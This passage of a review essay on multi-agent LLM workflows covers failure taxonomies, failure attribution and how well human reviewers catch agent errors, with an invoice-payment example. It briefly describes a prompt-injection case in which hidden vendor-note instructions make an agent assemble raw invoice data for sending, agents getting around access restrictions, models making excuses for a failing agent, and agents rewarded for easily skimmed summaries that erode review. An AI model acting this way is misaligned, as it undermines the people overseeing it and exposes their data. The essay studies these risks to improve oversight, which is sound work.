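The largest gain was 15.6 points, or five more working programs (13 out of 32 instead of 8). This is encouraging, but more than half the programs still failed. The new topology made no clear difference to AG2 with GPT-4, whereas better instructions helped with both models. It would be sensible for an office to try better instructions first, since instructions are also easier to change.

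### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough to prevent all these failures, and compare the systems to organizations where capable people fail because the structure is bad. The repairs show that design matters for a given model, but not how a better model would perform with the old design.

They also ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with two openly available models, CodeLlama-7B and the much stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and those runs come closer to a test. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which o1 reported each failure.

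| Failure | ChatDev, weaker model | ChatDev, stronger model | MetaGPT, weaker model | MetaGPT, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating finished steps | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Not knowing when to stop | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Drifting from the task | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 42 | 2 | 40 | 12 |
| Ending too early | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |
| No check, or an incomplete one | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |

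The stronger model nearly eliminated drifting in both systems. In ChatDev, whose agents talk in pairs until one ends the discussion, it barely reduced repetition or the failure to stop. In MetaGPT, which works like an assembly line, it greatly reduced both problems, but more runs ended too early and about half still lacked a proper check. Whether a better model helps therefore depends on the type of failure and the workflow. Some of the extreme figures for ChatDev may also reflect how o1 labels that system's conversations, since people didn't check these labels.

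Both of those models are now old, and the evidence from 2026 is less direct. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, adding a link between agents rescued far more failed runs than changing the model did. In Yang and Shi's telephone-company test, Gemini 3 Flash did far worse in the flawed team than alone. These results support the modest version of the conjecture, that a capable model can still fail in a badly designed workflow. Neither study counted the 14 types, so it is unknown whether they remain as common with the leading models of late 2026.

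### Failures in discussion

MAST covers whole workflows and gives little detail on how conversations go wrong. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks with groups of openly available models, mostly as debates of up to five rounds. They built their categories of communication failure from the 3,211 runs that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

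GPT-5.4-nano summarized each failed run and suggested labels, software grouped similar labels, and the researchers removed duplicates. The final taxonomy groups detailed error types into six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. To check the taxonomy, three people described what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed runs before they saw the categories. About 93% of the errors they described fitted one of the detailed types, so the taxonomy covers most of the errors that people notice.

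In 94.9% of the failed runs, the agents failed to recover from a mistake, and in 83.4% they had a problem with how they reached agreement. The most common specific failures were keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction (62.1%) and agreeing too early (59.6%). Errors peaked in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers.

Pitre and colleagues then labeled 500 multi-round debates that had ended correctly. Of these, 91% also contained at least one error.

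| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to recover | 37% | 94% |

The study concludes that failed groups make no more mistakes than successful ones but recover from fewer. This may be true, but the study's table is weak evidence for it. A debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition. Also, the model that labeled the failed debates had information about their outcome, but the model that labeled the successful ones did not.

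Another part of the study suggests that access to the outcome affects the labels. For 152 questions, the researchers selected one debate that ended correctly and one that didn't, and a model labeled all 304 debates with the outcomes hidden. Agreeing too early was about equally common in correct and incorrect debates. The gap may have disappeared because of hiding the outcomes, or because comparing debates on the same question removes differences in difficulty. Either way, early agreement would be a weaker sign of a wrong answer than it appears in the table.

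The comparisons between designs are stronger because the researchers changed one feature at a time and used the same questions. Giving agents access to retrieved documents lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts. Neither increasing the group from three agents to seven nor assigning explicit roles had a significant effect. Adding a supervisor reduced switching back and forth between answers but did not reduce the number of wrong results.

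The researchers also tracked whether groups kept their initial majority answer. Groups corrected a wrong majority answer about a third of the time and abandoned a correct one about 9% of the time. Discussion therefore helped on balance, unlike in several of the earlier debate experiments, but the effect varied greatly by task. Groups often corrected wrong answers on medical questions, where agents could consult textbooks. On ethical judgments, discussion changed 12% of all answers from right to wrong and only 3% from wrong to right. An agent that began in a correct minority changed the group's answer in about 30% of cases.

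### Warnings one round ahead

A workflow could pause for human review if a conversation shows signs of trouble before it ends. Pitre and colleagues trained a statistical model on the same 304 debates to predict, after each round, whether a particular error would begin in the next one. The model used only the agents' answers and stated confidence, including how divided the group was and which agents had changed their answers, and not the text of their arguments.

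| Error predicted | Share of affected debates caught | Share of warned debates that were affected |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 69% | 60% |
| Not recovering after a disagreement | 70% | 52% |
| Not recovering after an agent answered "unknown" | 74% | 88% |

In 100 debates like these, about 44 would involve early agreement. The model would warn about 50 debates, 30 of them correctly, and miss 14 affected ones. It would therefore catch about two-thirds of cases, which the paper's introduction overstates as a very high share. A person who had to step in at each warning would interrupt half the debates, 20 of them unnecessarily. A simpler rule that warns whenever agents disagree catches 97% of cases, but only because it warns about nearly every debate.

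The result in the last row looks more useful, but it doesn't require a trained model. A rule that warns whenever an agent answers "unknown" caught 92% of these cases, and 74% of its warnings were right. An office could write that rule in one line of code and have the workflow look for more evidence after each warning.

One round also gives people little time to respond, since most of these debates had at most five rounds. The predictions concern errors in the discussion, not wrong final answers, and debates that ended in a correct answer contained about as many of these errors as those that didn't. Pitre and colleagues didn't test whether acting on a warning improves the result.

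### Naming the agent and the step

Someone who has to repair a workflow needs to know the type of failure, and also which agent made the mistake and when. Identifying the agent and the moment is called failure attribution. Researchers do this by looking for the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Suppose the reader leaves out the telephone order, the matcher reports an unexplained difference of 800 euros, and the payer still sends the full 4,800. In fact, the building manager never ordered the two visits. Correcting the reader's omission might have led the office to call the manager and discover this, but it might also have led the matcher to accept the invoice. Stopping the payer would certainly have prevented the payment. Which error is decisive depends on what would have happened after each correction, and the trace doesn't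 record that.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test of failure attribution. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with 184 human annotations that name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The annotators didn't always agree, so the labels are partly a matter of judgment. The best language-model methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero.

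Newer methods give the model more structure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, argue that models tend to blame conspicuous but harmless slips, such as a formatting error that a later agent repairs. Their method works in stages:

1. A language model lists everything in the trace that looks wrong, with a reason for each.
2. It draws a graph of which steps depended on which. A link from one step to a later one requires a judgment that the later step wouldn't have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
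3. Using the graph and the whole trace, it proposes a decisive error.
4. It searches the steps connected to that error, in both directions. For each candidate, it writes a version of the trace that is corrected up to that step and unchanged afterwards, estimates the outcome, and measures how close this comes to the right answer.

In tests with six models on Who&When, this improved accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods. Those methods are stronger than the ones from 2025, so the gain can't simply be added to the original accuracy of 14.2%.

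The method has two drawbacks for anyone investigating a real failure. It uses the right answer to write the corrections, which an office still working out what it owes may not have. The language model also predicts the outcome instead of rerunning the workflow. The corrected traces can be inconsistent because the steps after a correction are unchanged. For example, if the matcher's figure changes to 4,000 euros, a later message may still refer to 4,800.

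*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that attribution methods mainly rely on traces and don't explicitly use the communication topology. This seems wasteful, since the developer usually knows the topology. If the paying agent receives only the matching agent's summary, and the summary omits the telephone order, the paying agent's failure to notice the order can't be the first mistake, so an investigator can look at earlier steps.

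Letting the investigating model run code may help more. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents a system that decides whether a programming agent failed through its own fault or because the task was defective. The best version used GPT-5.2 Codex and could run code and tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. It agreed with people at a kappa of 0.83, though the benefit of running code depended on the model. Choosing between agent and task is much easier than finding one faulty step among a hundred, so this result doesn't mean that attributing failures in teams of agents is close to solved.

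### What low accuracy means for blame and repair

Because the method identifies the correct step only 14.2% of the time, a developer who corrects the step it identifies will correct the wrong one about six times in seven. The result can still help a developer decide where to start reading, but rewriting an agent's instructions because of it could damage an agent that was working properly.

Even 53.5% accuracy is far too low for assigning responsibility. If one company supplied the reader and another the payer, and they disputed who should cover the 800 euros, a method that names the wrong agent nearly half the time couldn't settle the dispute. Collecting many cases wouldn't necessarily help either, because the errors may consistently favor the same party. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, for example, weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and generated plausible excuses for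 the agent.

The earliest mistake is not always the one most worth fixing. If the reader agent occasionally misreads a scan, a check before payment could catch both its errors and the matcher's. The decisive error may also lie in the workflow's design rather than with any agent. When the phone agent in AppWorld withheld the username format, the developer could have fixed this by requiring the format in every login message.

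A better test of a suspected cause is to correct the step and run the workflow again from there, as *DoVer* does. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so one success proves little. The office could copy the workflow into a sandbox with a simulated bank, then rerun it from the suspected step ten times without changes and ten times with the correction. If it pays the right amount in three of the unchanged runs and nine of the corrected ones, the step probably mattered. To make this possible, the office has to start saving checkpoints and recording what each agent receives before anything goes wrong.

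## Tests of human reviewers

An approval step prevents a wrong payment only if the person who sees the request refuses it. Software tests can't show whether a reviewer will do so. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), for example, an approval gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but a program generated the approvals at random. The paper acknowledges that this tests the gate and not human judgment.

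In the invoice office, the accountant must be paying attention when the request arrives. The screen must show what the decision depends on, including the contract and the note about the telephone order. The accountant also needs to know how such contracts work, have a few minutes to compare the figures, and be able to refuse without getting into trouble over a late payment.

### Automation bias and Article 14

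Even a reviewer with all these advantages may lean toward approval. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Anchoring is a related tendency to agree with a suggestion seen before forming one's own view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make the participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made them more racially disparate.

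Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarize it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the Act expects overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what the system produces. Mitchell and her coauthors object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision.

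The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the duties that now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring and employment screening. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. A program that pays cleaning invoices probably falls into neither group.

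### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before many of its actions. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automatic check would make most of these decisions by default. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes a test of how well people make these decisions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

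Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught the command, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate did not change with session length.

People and the check also tended to catch the same commands. The check let 116 through, and the testers caught six of these. They would have caught about 16 (13.6% of 116) if their misses had been independent of the check's. Adding those six refusals to the check's would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only what the check had let through might do better, with fewer prompts to read, but Anthropic didn't report testing this.

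Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic concludes that many people approve permission requests by reflex and look at plans more carefully.

### How far the result carries

With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A more serious doubt is how well the test represents real work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted file would not have affected them. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched agents depended on risk, trust and time pressure. People protecting their own code might therefore catch more. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

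Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product. Its announcement doesn't include the commands or report how many safe ones the check blocked during the study. The number of safe commands blocked matters because a useless check that blocked everything would also have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

Fatigue or habit may explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but the mix of testers may also have changed. People who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so a larger share of the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been careless from the start. Assigning the position of the dangerous command at random would help rule this out, but the announcement doesn't state whether the researchers did so.

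The gap between 3% and 39% is weaker evidence because neither percentage measures how many bad proposals people missed. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and if one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design or have changed their minds.

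The study measured responses to repeated prompts from a single coding agent. An accountant approving three payments a week, each with the contract attached, has a different task, so the 13.6% can't be used as the catch rate for every approval step in a multi-agent workflow. It is more relevant to a workflow in which five agents each request permission for every tool call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of this situation, which it calls "oversight saturation", because the amount of activity to review grows with the number of agents. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

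### What the reviewer can see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which an agent's request for permission looks harmless and the danger lies in earlier steps. In one, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then requests permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

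Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts. One listed all the events in chronological order, and the other connected the relevant events and stated their combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
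|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The call, the user's instructions and a log of all events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, connected and summarized | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came with the additional information. The last step, which only rearranged that information, may also have reduced unsafe approvals, but the adjusted estimate ranges from a 20-point decrease to a 4-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest displays.

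Half the requests in this study were unsafe, which is far more than would be normal in an office. If only ten in a thousand were unsafe and people responded at the same rates, moving from the short description to the connected summary would prevent about three unsafe approvals. People would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend almost five more hours reading. That may be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar entries. Reviewers might also become less alert when unsafe requests are rare, as they were in Anthropic's study.

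But more explanation doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of *Magentic-UI*, each with 12 participants. In the first, people using the existing display often missed small errors. One participant believed a log entry that three items were in a shopping cart, when the browser showed two. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped participants find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

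People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three designs, and a flowchart of that process was the least effective. This seems to conflict with *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that a graph of a finished run helped people judge it. Their program, Trace2Flow, converts an agent's trace into a workflow diagram. Users can open each step, read its inputs and outputs, and rerun it.

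Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs, sometimes with only the chat and results and sometimes with the diagram as well. They judged the run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions without the diagram (30%) and 15 of 23 with it (65%). The benefit depended on whether the error changed the diagram:

| Error in the run | Correct without the diagram | Correct with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
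| The prompt left out one of three lists of books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The missing book list showed up as a missing branch, but the fictional place was easy to miss because it was only text inside one step. A misread number of visits would be just as easy to miss in a diagram of the invoice workflow.

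How people used the evidence seems to have mattered as much as having it. People who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23, though this may be because careful people were more likely to compare. The study doesn't show whether the diagram also makes people reject good runs, because every run contained an error and someone who rejected them all would have had a perfect score.

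### Skill and misplaced confidence

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people notice errors that nothing draws attention to. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed six programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a check in two, and passed the check despite a silent defect in two. The instructions had warned participants that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

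Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A workflow that requests a second review only when the first reviewer feels unsure would have missed most of the unfixed defects.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they dealt with the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but part of that time presumably went into fixing it.

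### When to involve the reviewer

An approval step can come before the work, during it or at the end. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 people on live websites. It notes that researchers have mostly studied features such as approval steps in isolation. The evidence for choosing among plan review, step review and intervention on demand is therefore incomplete.

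*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between checking every step and checking at the end as a problem of saving time. As an invented example, suppose a run has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and a check takes 20 seconds and finds every error. The agent then repeats the faulty step and everything after it, this time correctly. The table gives the average time spent on checking and repeating work.

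| Length of each step | Check after every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.8 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5.8 minutes | 12.2 minutes |

Frequent checks are worthwhile when repeating work takes a lot of time or money. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer never misses anything and that every step can be repeated, so it doesn't apply to a step that sends money.

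Reviewing a plan lets people object early, but a plausible plan can also reassure them too much. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested a daily assistant whose users could help plan and then approve or change each action. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it as finding that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

Supervising an agent can help people avoid manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites designed to manipulate them, for instance through hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and several said their focus had narrowed.

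*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approving every action with two ways of reducing the number of approval requests. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of e-mail and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The first group decided on every action. For the second, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 excessive ones. The third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

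| | Approve every action | Model selects the requests | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules rarely decided whether an action could go ahead. They then approved more of the excessive actions than the other groups did. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had screened out the worst ones, but Yan didn't test this. The groups may also have differed from the start, since Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the standing-rules group and the first group remained statistically reliable.

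More surprisingly, the second group blocked no more of the excessive requests than the people who saw all 18, even though removing eight routine requests left them with a list in which seven of ten were excessive. Cutting the number of prompts didn't make people stricter in a session of a few minutes, though it may still help over a long working day. Not every approval was a mistake. Most people in all three groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but did little harm.

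Reviewers in these experiments missed from 24% of errors in the best of Hossain and colleagues' conditions to 86% in Anthropic's test. The mathematical models had no figure for this miss rate. The range reflects different people, tasks and displays, so an office would have to measure its own reviewers' miss rate.

### Do agents weaken their own reviewers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people perform poorly partly because of how developers design agents. A user has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and interrupts with requests that become routine. To judge a request properly, the user has to remember what the agent has done and anticipate what it will do next, but current interfaces help little with either.

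Their argument covers loss of skill as well as fatigue. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An accountant who stops comparing invoices with contracts because the matcher does it will gradually get worse at spotting the matcher's mistakes.

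The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may train or evaluate an agent using people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training rewards the agent for producing more of them, which makes careful review even less likely. The loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't document a system in which the entire loop occurred.

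The evidence is strongest for the first part of the argument. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's findings on long sessions and Dissanayake and colleagues' findings on silent defects also support this part. None of these studies followed people for months, so they don't show a lasting loss of skill. For evidence of such a loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research in other settings, users' own reports, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

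Some evidence also suggests that people adapt. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will learn to handle agents as they learned to handle search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, whereas an agent needs authorization for a series of actions while it runs. They think better displays are necessary but can't make up for exhausted or unqualified reviewers.

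They propose six groups of remedies. The table gives one or two examples of each and the most relevant evidence from tests with agents.

| Remedy | Example for the invoice office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The accountant writes down the amount owed before seeing the matcher's figure | No direct test in these studies |
| Decision design | Code checks the arithmetic first, and related actions appear together | Fuller information helped in Hossain and colleagues' study; standing rules did not help in Yan's |
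| Behavioral monitoring | A manager plants a false invoice to see whether the accountant catches it | Anthropic's test shows that planted errors can measure attention |
| Training and exercises | The accountant matches some invoices by hand each month | Skilled programmers fixed more defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, which didn't test training |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and change tasks | Anthropic's decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but nobody tested breaks |
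| Role design | The approver has no payment-speed target | No direct test in these studies |

The case for friction comes mainly from experiments with AI advice. Having reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the agent's proposal should reduce anchoring, and it leaves a record of their initial judgment. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so people may turn the friction off if their company lets them.

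Planted errors could remind reviewers to stay alert as well as measure their attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who had just seen the agent's code visibly fail fixed the silent defect in the next task 12 times out of 24. If a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it only once in 11. The samples are small, and seeing code fail in one's own task differs from learning that one has missed a planted error. Still, the result suggests that a reminder wears off quickly, so an occasional planted invoice probably wouldn't keep an accountant alert all month.

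Monitoring reviewers also has a drawback that Mitchell and colleagues recognize. Records of how long reviewers take and how often they refuse are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use them to judge performance. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait before clicking.

Role design deals with whether reviewers are free to refuse a request. The user studies largely assumed that they were, and their participants could reject a request without delaying a colleague or annoying a supplier. An accountant whose manager wants every invoice paid by Friday may notice the extra 800 euros and still approve the invoice, and a better approval screen wouldn't prevent this.

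## Deployed workflows in surveys, usage records and incident reports

In tests of reviewers, researchers decide when a person sees a request and what it contains. Developers and users make those choices in a working system, so researchers have to ask them what they chose or examine records of use.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on 306 survey responses from people who build agents and on interviews with the teams behind 20 systems, all collected between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the 20 systems were in full use, and six were in pilot tests with real users. The main survey results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot, and leave out prototypes, research projects and retired systems.

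### Short runs and fixed steps

Developers of 60 of the 86 systems reported how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes. For 68% the number was fewer than ten, and for 47% fewer than five. By comparison, the centralized team in Kim and colleagues' experiments averaged about 28 turns per task, and the hybrid team 44. A step may not be quite the same as a turn, but most of these deployed systems seem to run for much less time on their own than the teams researchers test.

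Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows, in which the developer sets the order of the tasks and the agent decides only how to do each one. In one insurance system, the agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent updates old code in a sandbox, and its changes must pass tests before they leave the sandbox.

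The interviewed developers said they limit agents in this way to keep them reliable and let experts oversee them. Many also limit what the agents can do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent that investigates server failures can write a report and propose a repair, but an engineer has to make the repair. Another team gave each agent the same access rights as its user, but the agent could still get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

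Pan and colleagues don't separate multi-agent workflows from single agents that follow a fixed series of steps, so their results, including the 68%, describe agents in general rather than multi-agent systems. A team of agents could take far more or far fewer steps between interventions.

### How developers check the results

Only 31 developers of deployed systems answered the question about how they check outputs.

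| Method | Share | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| People check outputs | 74% | 23 of 31 |
| A language model acts as judge | 52% | 16 of 31 |
| Code applies fixed rules | 42% | 13 of 31 |

The paper's abstract describes 74% of systems as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but the developers' answers show only that they use it. Developers could choose more than one answer, and 12 of the 16 systems that used a model as judge also used human evaluation. The 74% also includes checks during development, such as experts grading test answers, so it isn't the share of systems with an approval step.

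In the interviews, every team that used a model as judge also had people review some outputs. The judge rated its confidence in each response, and the team sent low-confidence cases to experts. Two teams also sent experts a random sample of high-confidence cases. Without that sample, experts would never review cases where the judge was confident but wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the run itself. This is easier when runs are short and users can wait. About two-thirds of deployed systems in the survey can take minutes or longer to respond, so a pause for approval may be a minor delay. But the survey doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers catch, so it can't show whether human checking works.

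### Who answers such surveys

Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through a conference on agents at the University of California, Berkeley, a meetup, an online course and professional networks. These respondents probably know more about agents than people at the average company that installs one. For the interviews, the researchers started with their own professional contacts, and some companies couldn't take part because of their policies. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The main results exclude abandoned systems, so they can't show whether those systems had longer runs or fewer checks than the ones that survived.

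The results can depend heavily on who takes part. In the survey, 61% of deployed systems used a ready-made framework such as LangGraph, but 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had built their own software. Two of those teams had started with a framework and abandoned it before full deployment. The default settings of Microsoft's and LangChain's toolkits therefore affect only some deployed workflows.

All the questions were optional, and the 74% figure for human checking covers only 31 of the 86 deployed systems. With so few answers, chance alone could move it by about 15 percentage points either way. If only half of the other 55 systems used human checking, the share among all 86 would be about 59%. Developers may also overstate how carefully they check, and nobody audited their answers. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice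 is.

No survey from 2026 seems to have repeated these questions. The closest update is *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), a review of 234 conference talks by people who build and deploy agents. Conference speakers also choose to take part, and they probably prefer to talk about projects that went well. The talks are useful for design ideas, but they can't show whether developers now let agents run longer than in 2025.

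### From approving to interrupting

Usage records include people who don't answer surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking first, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

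Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

These two trends are consistent if users move from approving steps to watching the run. When the agent asks before each action, a user who dislikes a command can refuse it and rarely needs to interrupt. With automatic approval, the user has to interrupt the agent while it is working. An experienced user may therefore correct the agent as much as before, only later.

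Anthropic favors this explanation but acknowledges others. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding a setting they already wanted.

The most experienced users were also unusually active. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted agents more from the start. The post doesn't compare interruptions in sessions with and without automatic approval, so it's unclear how closely people watched the runs they had approved in advance.

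### Were the interruptions good ones?

An interruption rate doesn't measure what share of mistakes a user catches. Suppose 12 of 100 turns contain a mistake that someone should stop, and a user interrupts nine turns, a rate of 9%. If eight of those interruptions stop a mistake, the user catches two-thirds of the mistakes. If only two do, the user catches a sixth of them and needlessly interrupts seven turns.

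To tell these users apart, Anthropic would need to know which turns contained mistakes, including turns that nobody interrupted. Instead, it had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions therefore had nothing to do with catching a dangerous action.

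Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and improvements to the product could explain both changes. The drop in interventions also doesn't show that people intervened at the right moments, since they may have intervened less because the agent needed less help.

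Watching also works only if there is time to react. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, and few people would watch a screen closely for that long. A programmer who notices a bad change late can often undo it, but the invoice office can't undo a bank transfer by interrupting the payer a minute afterwards. Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower or look different in fields where results are harder to check than in software.

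The agent can also stop by itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This safeguard is useful when the agent recognizes that it is unsure, but a matcher that has confidently misread the number of visits has no reason to ask.

### What the records show beyond Claude Code

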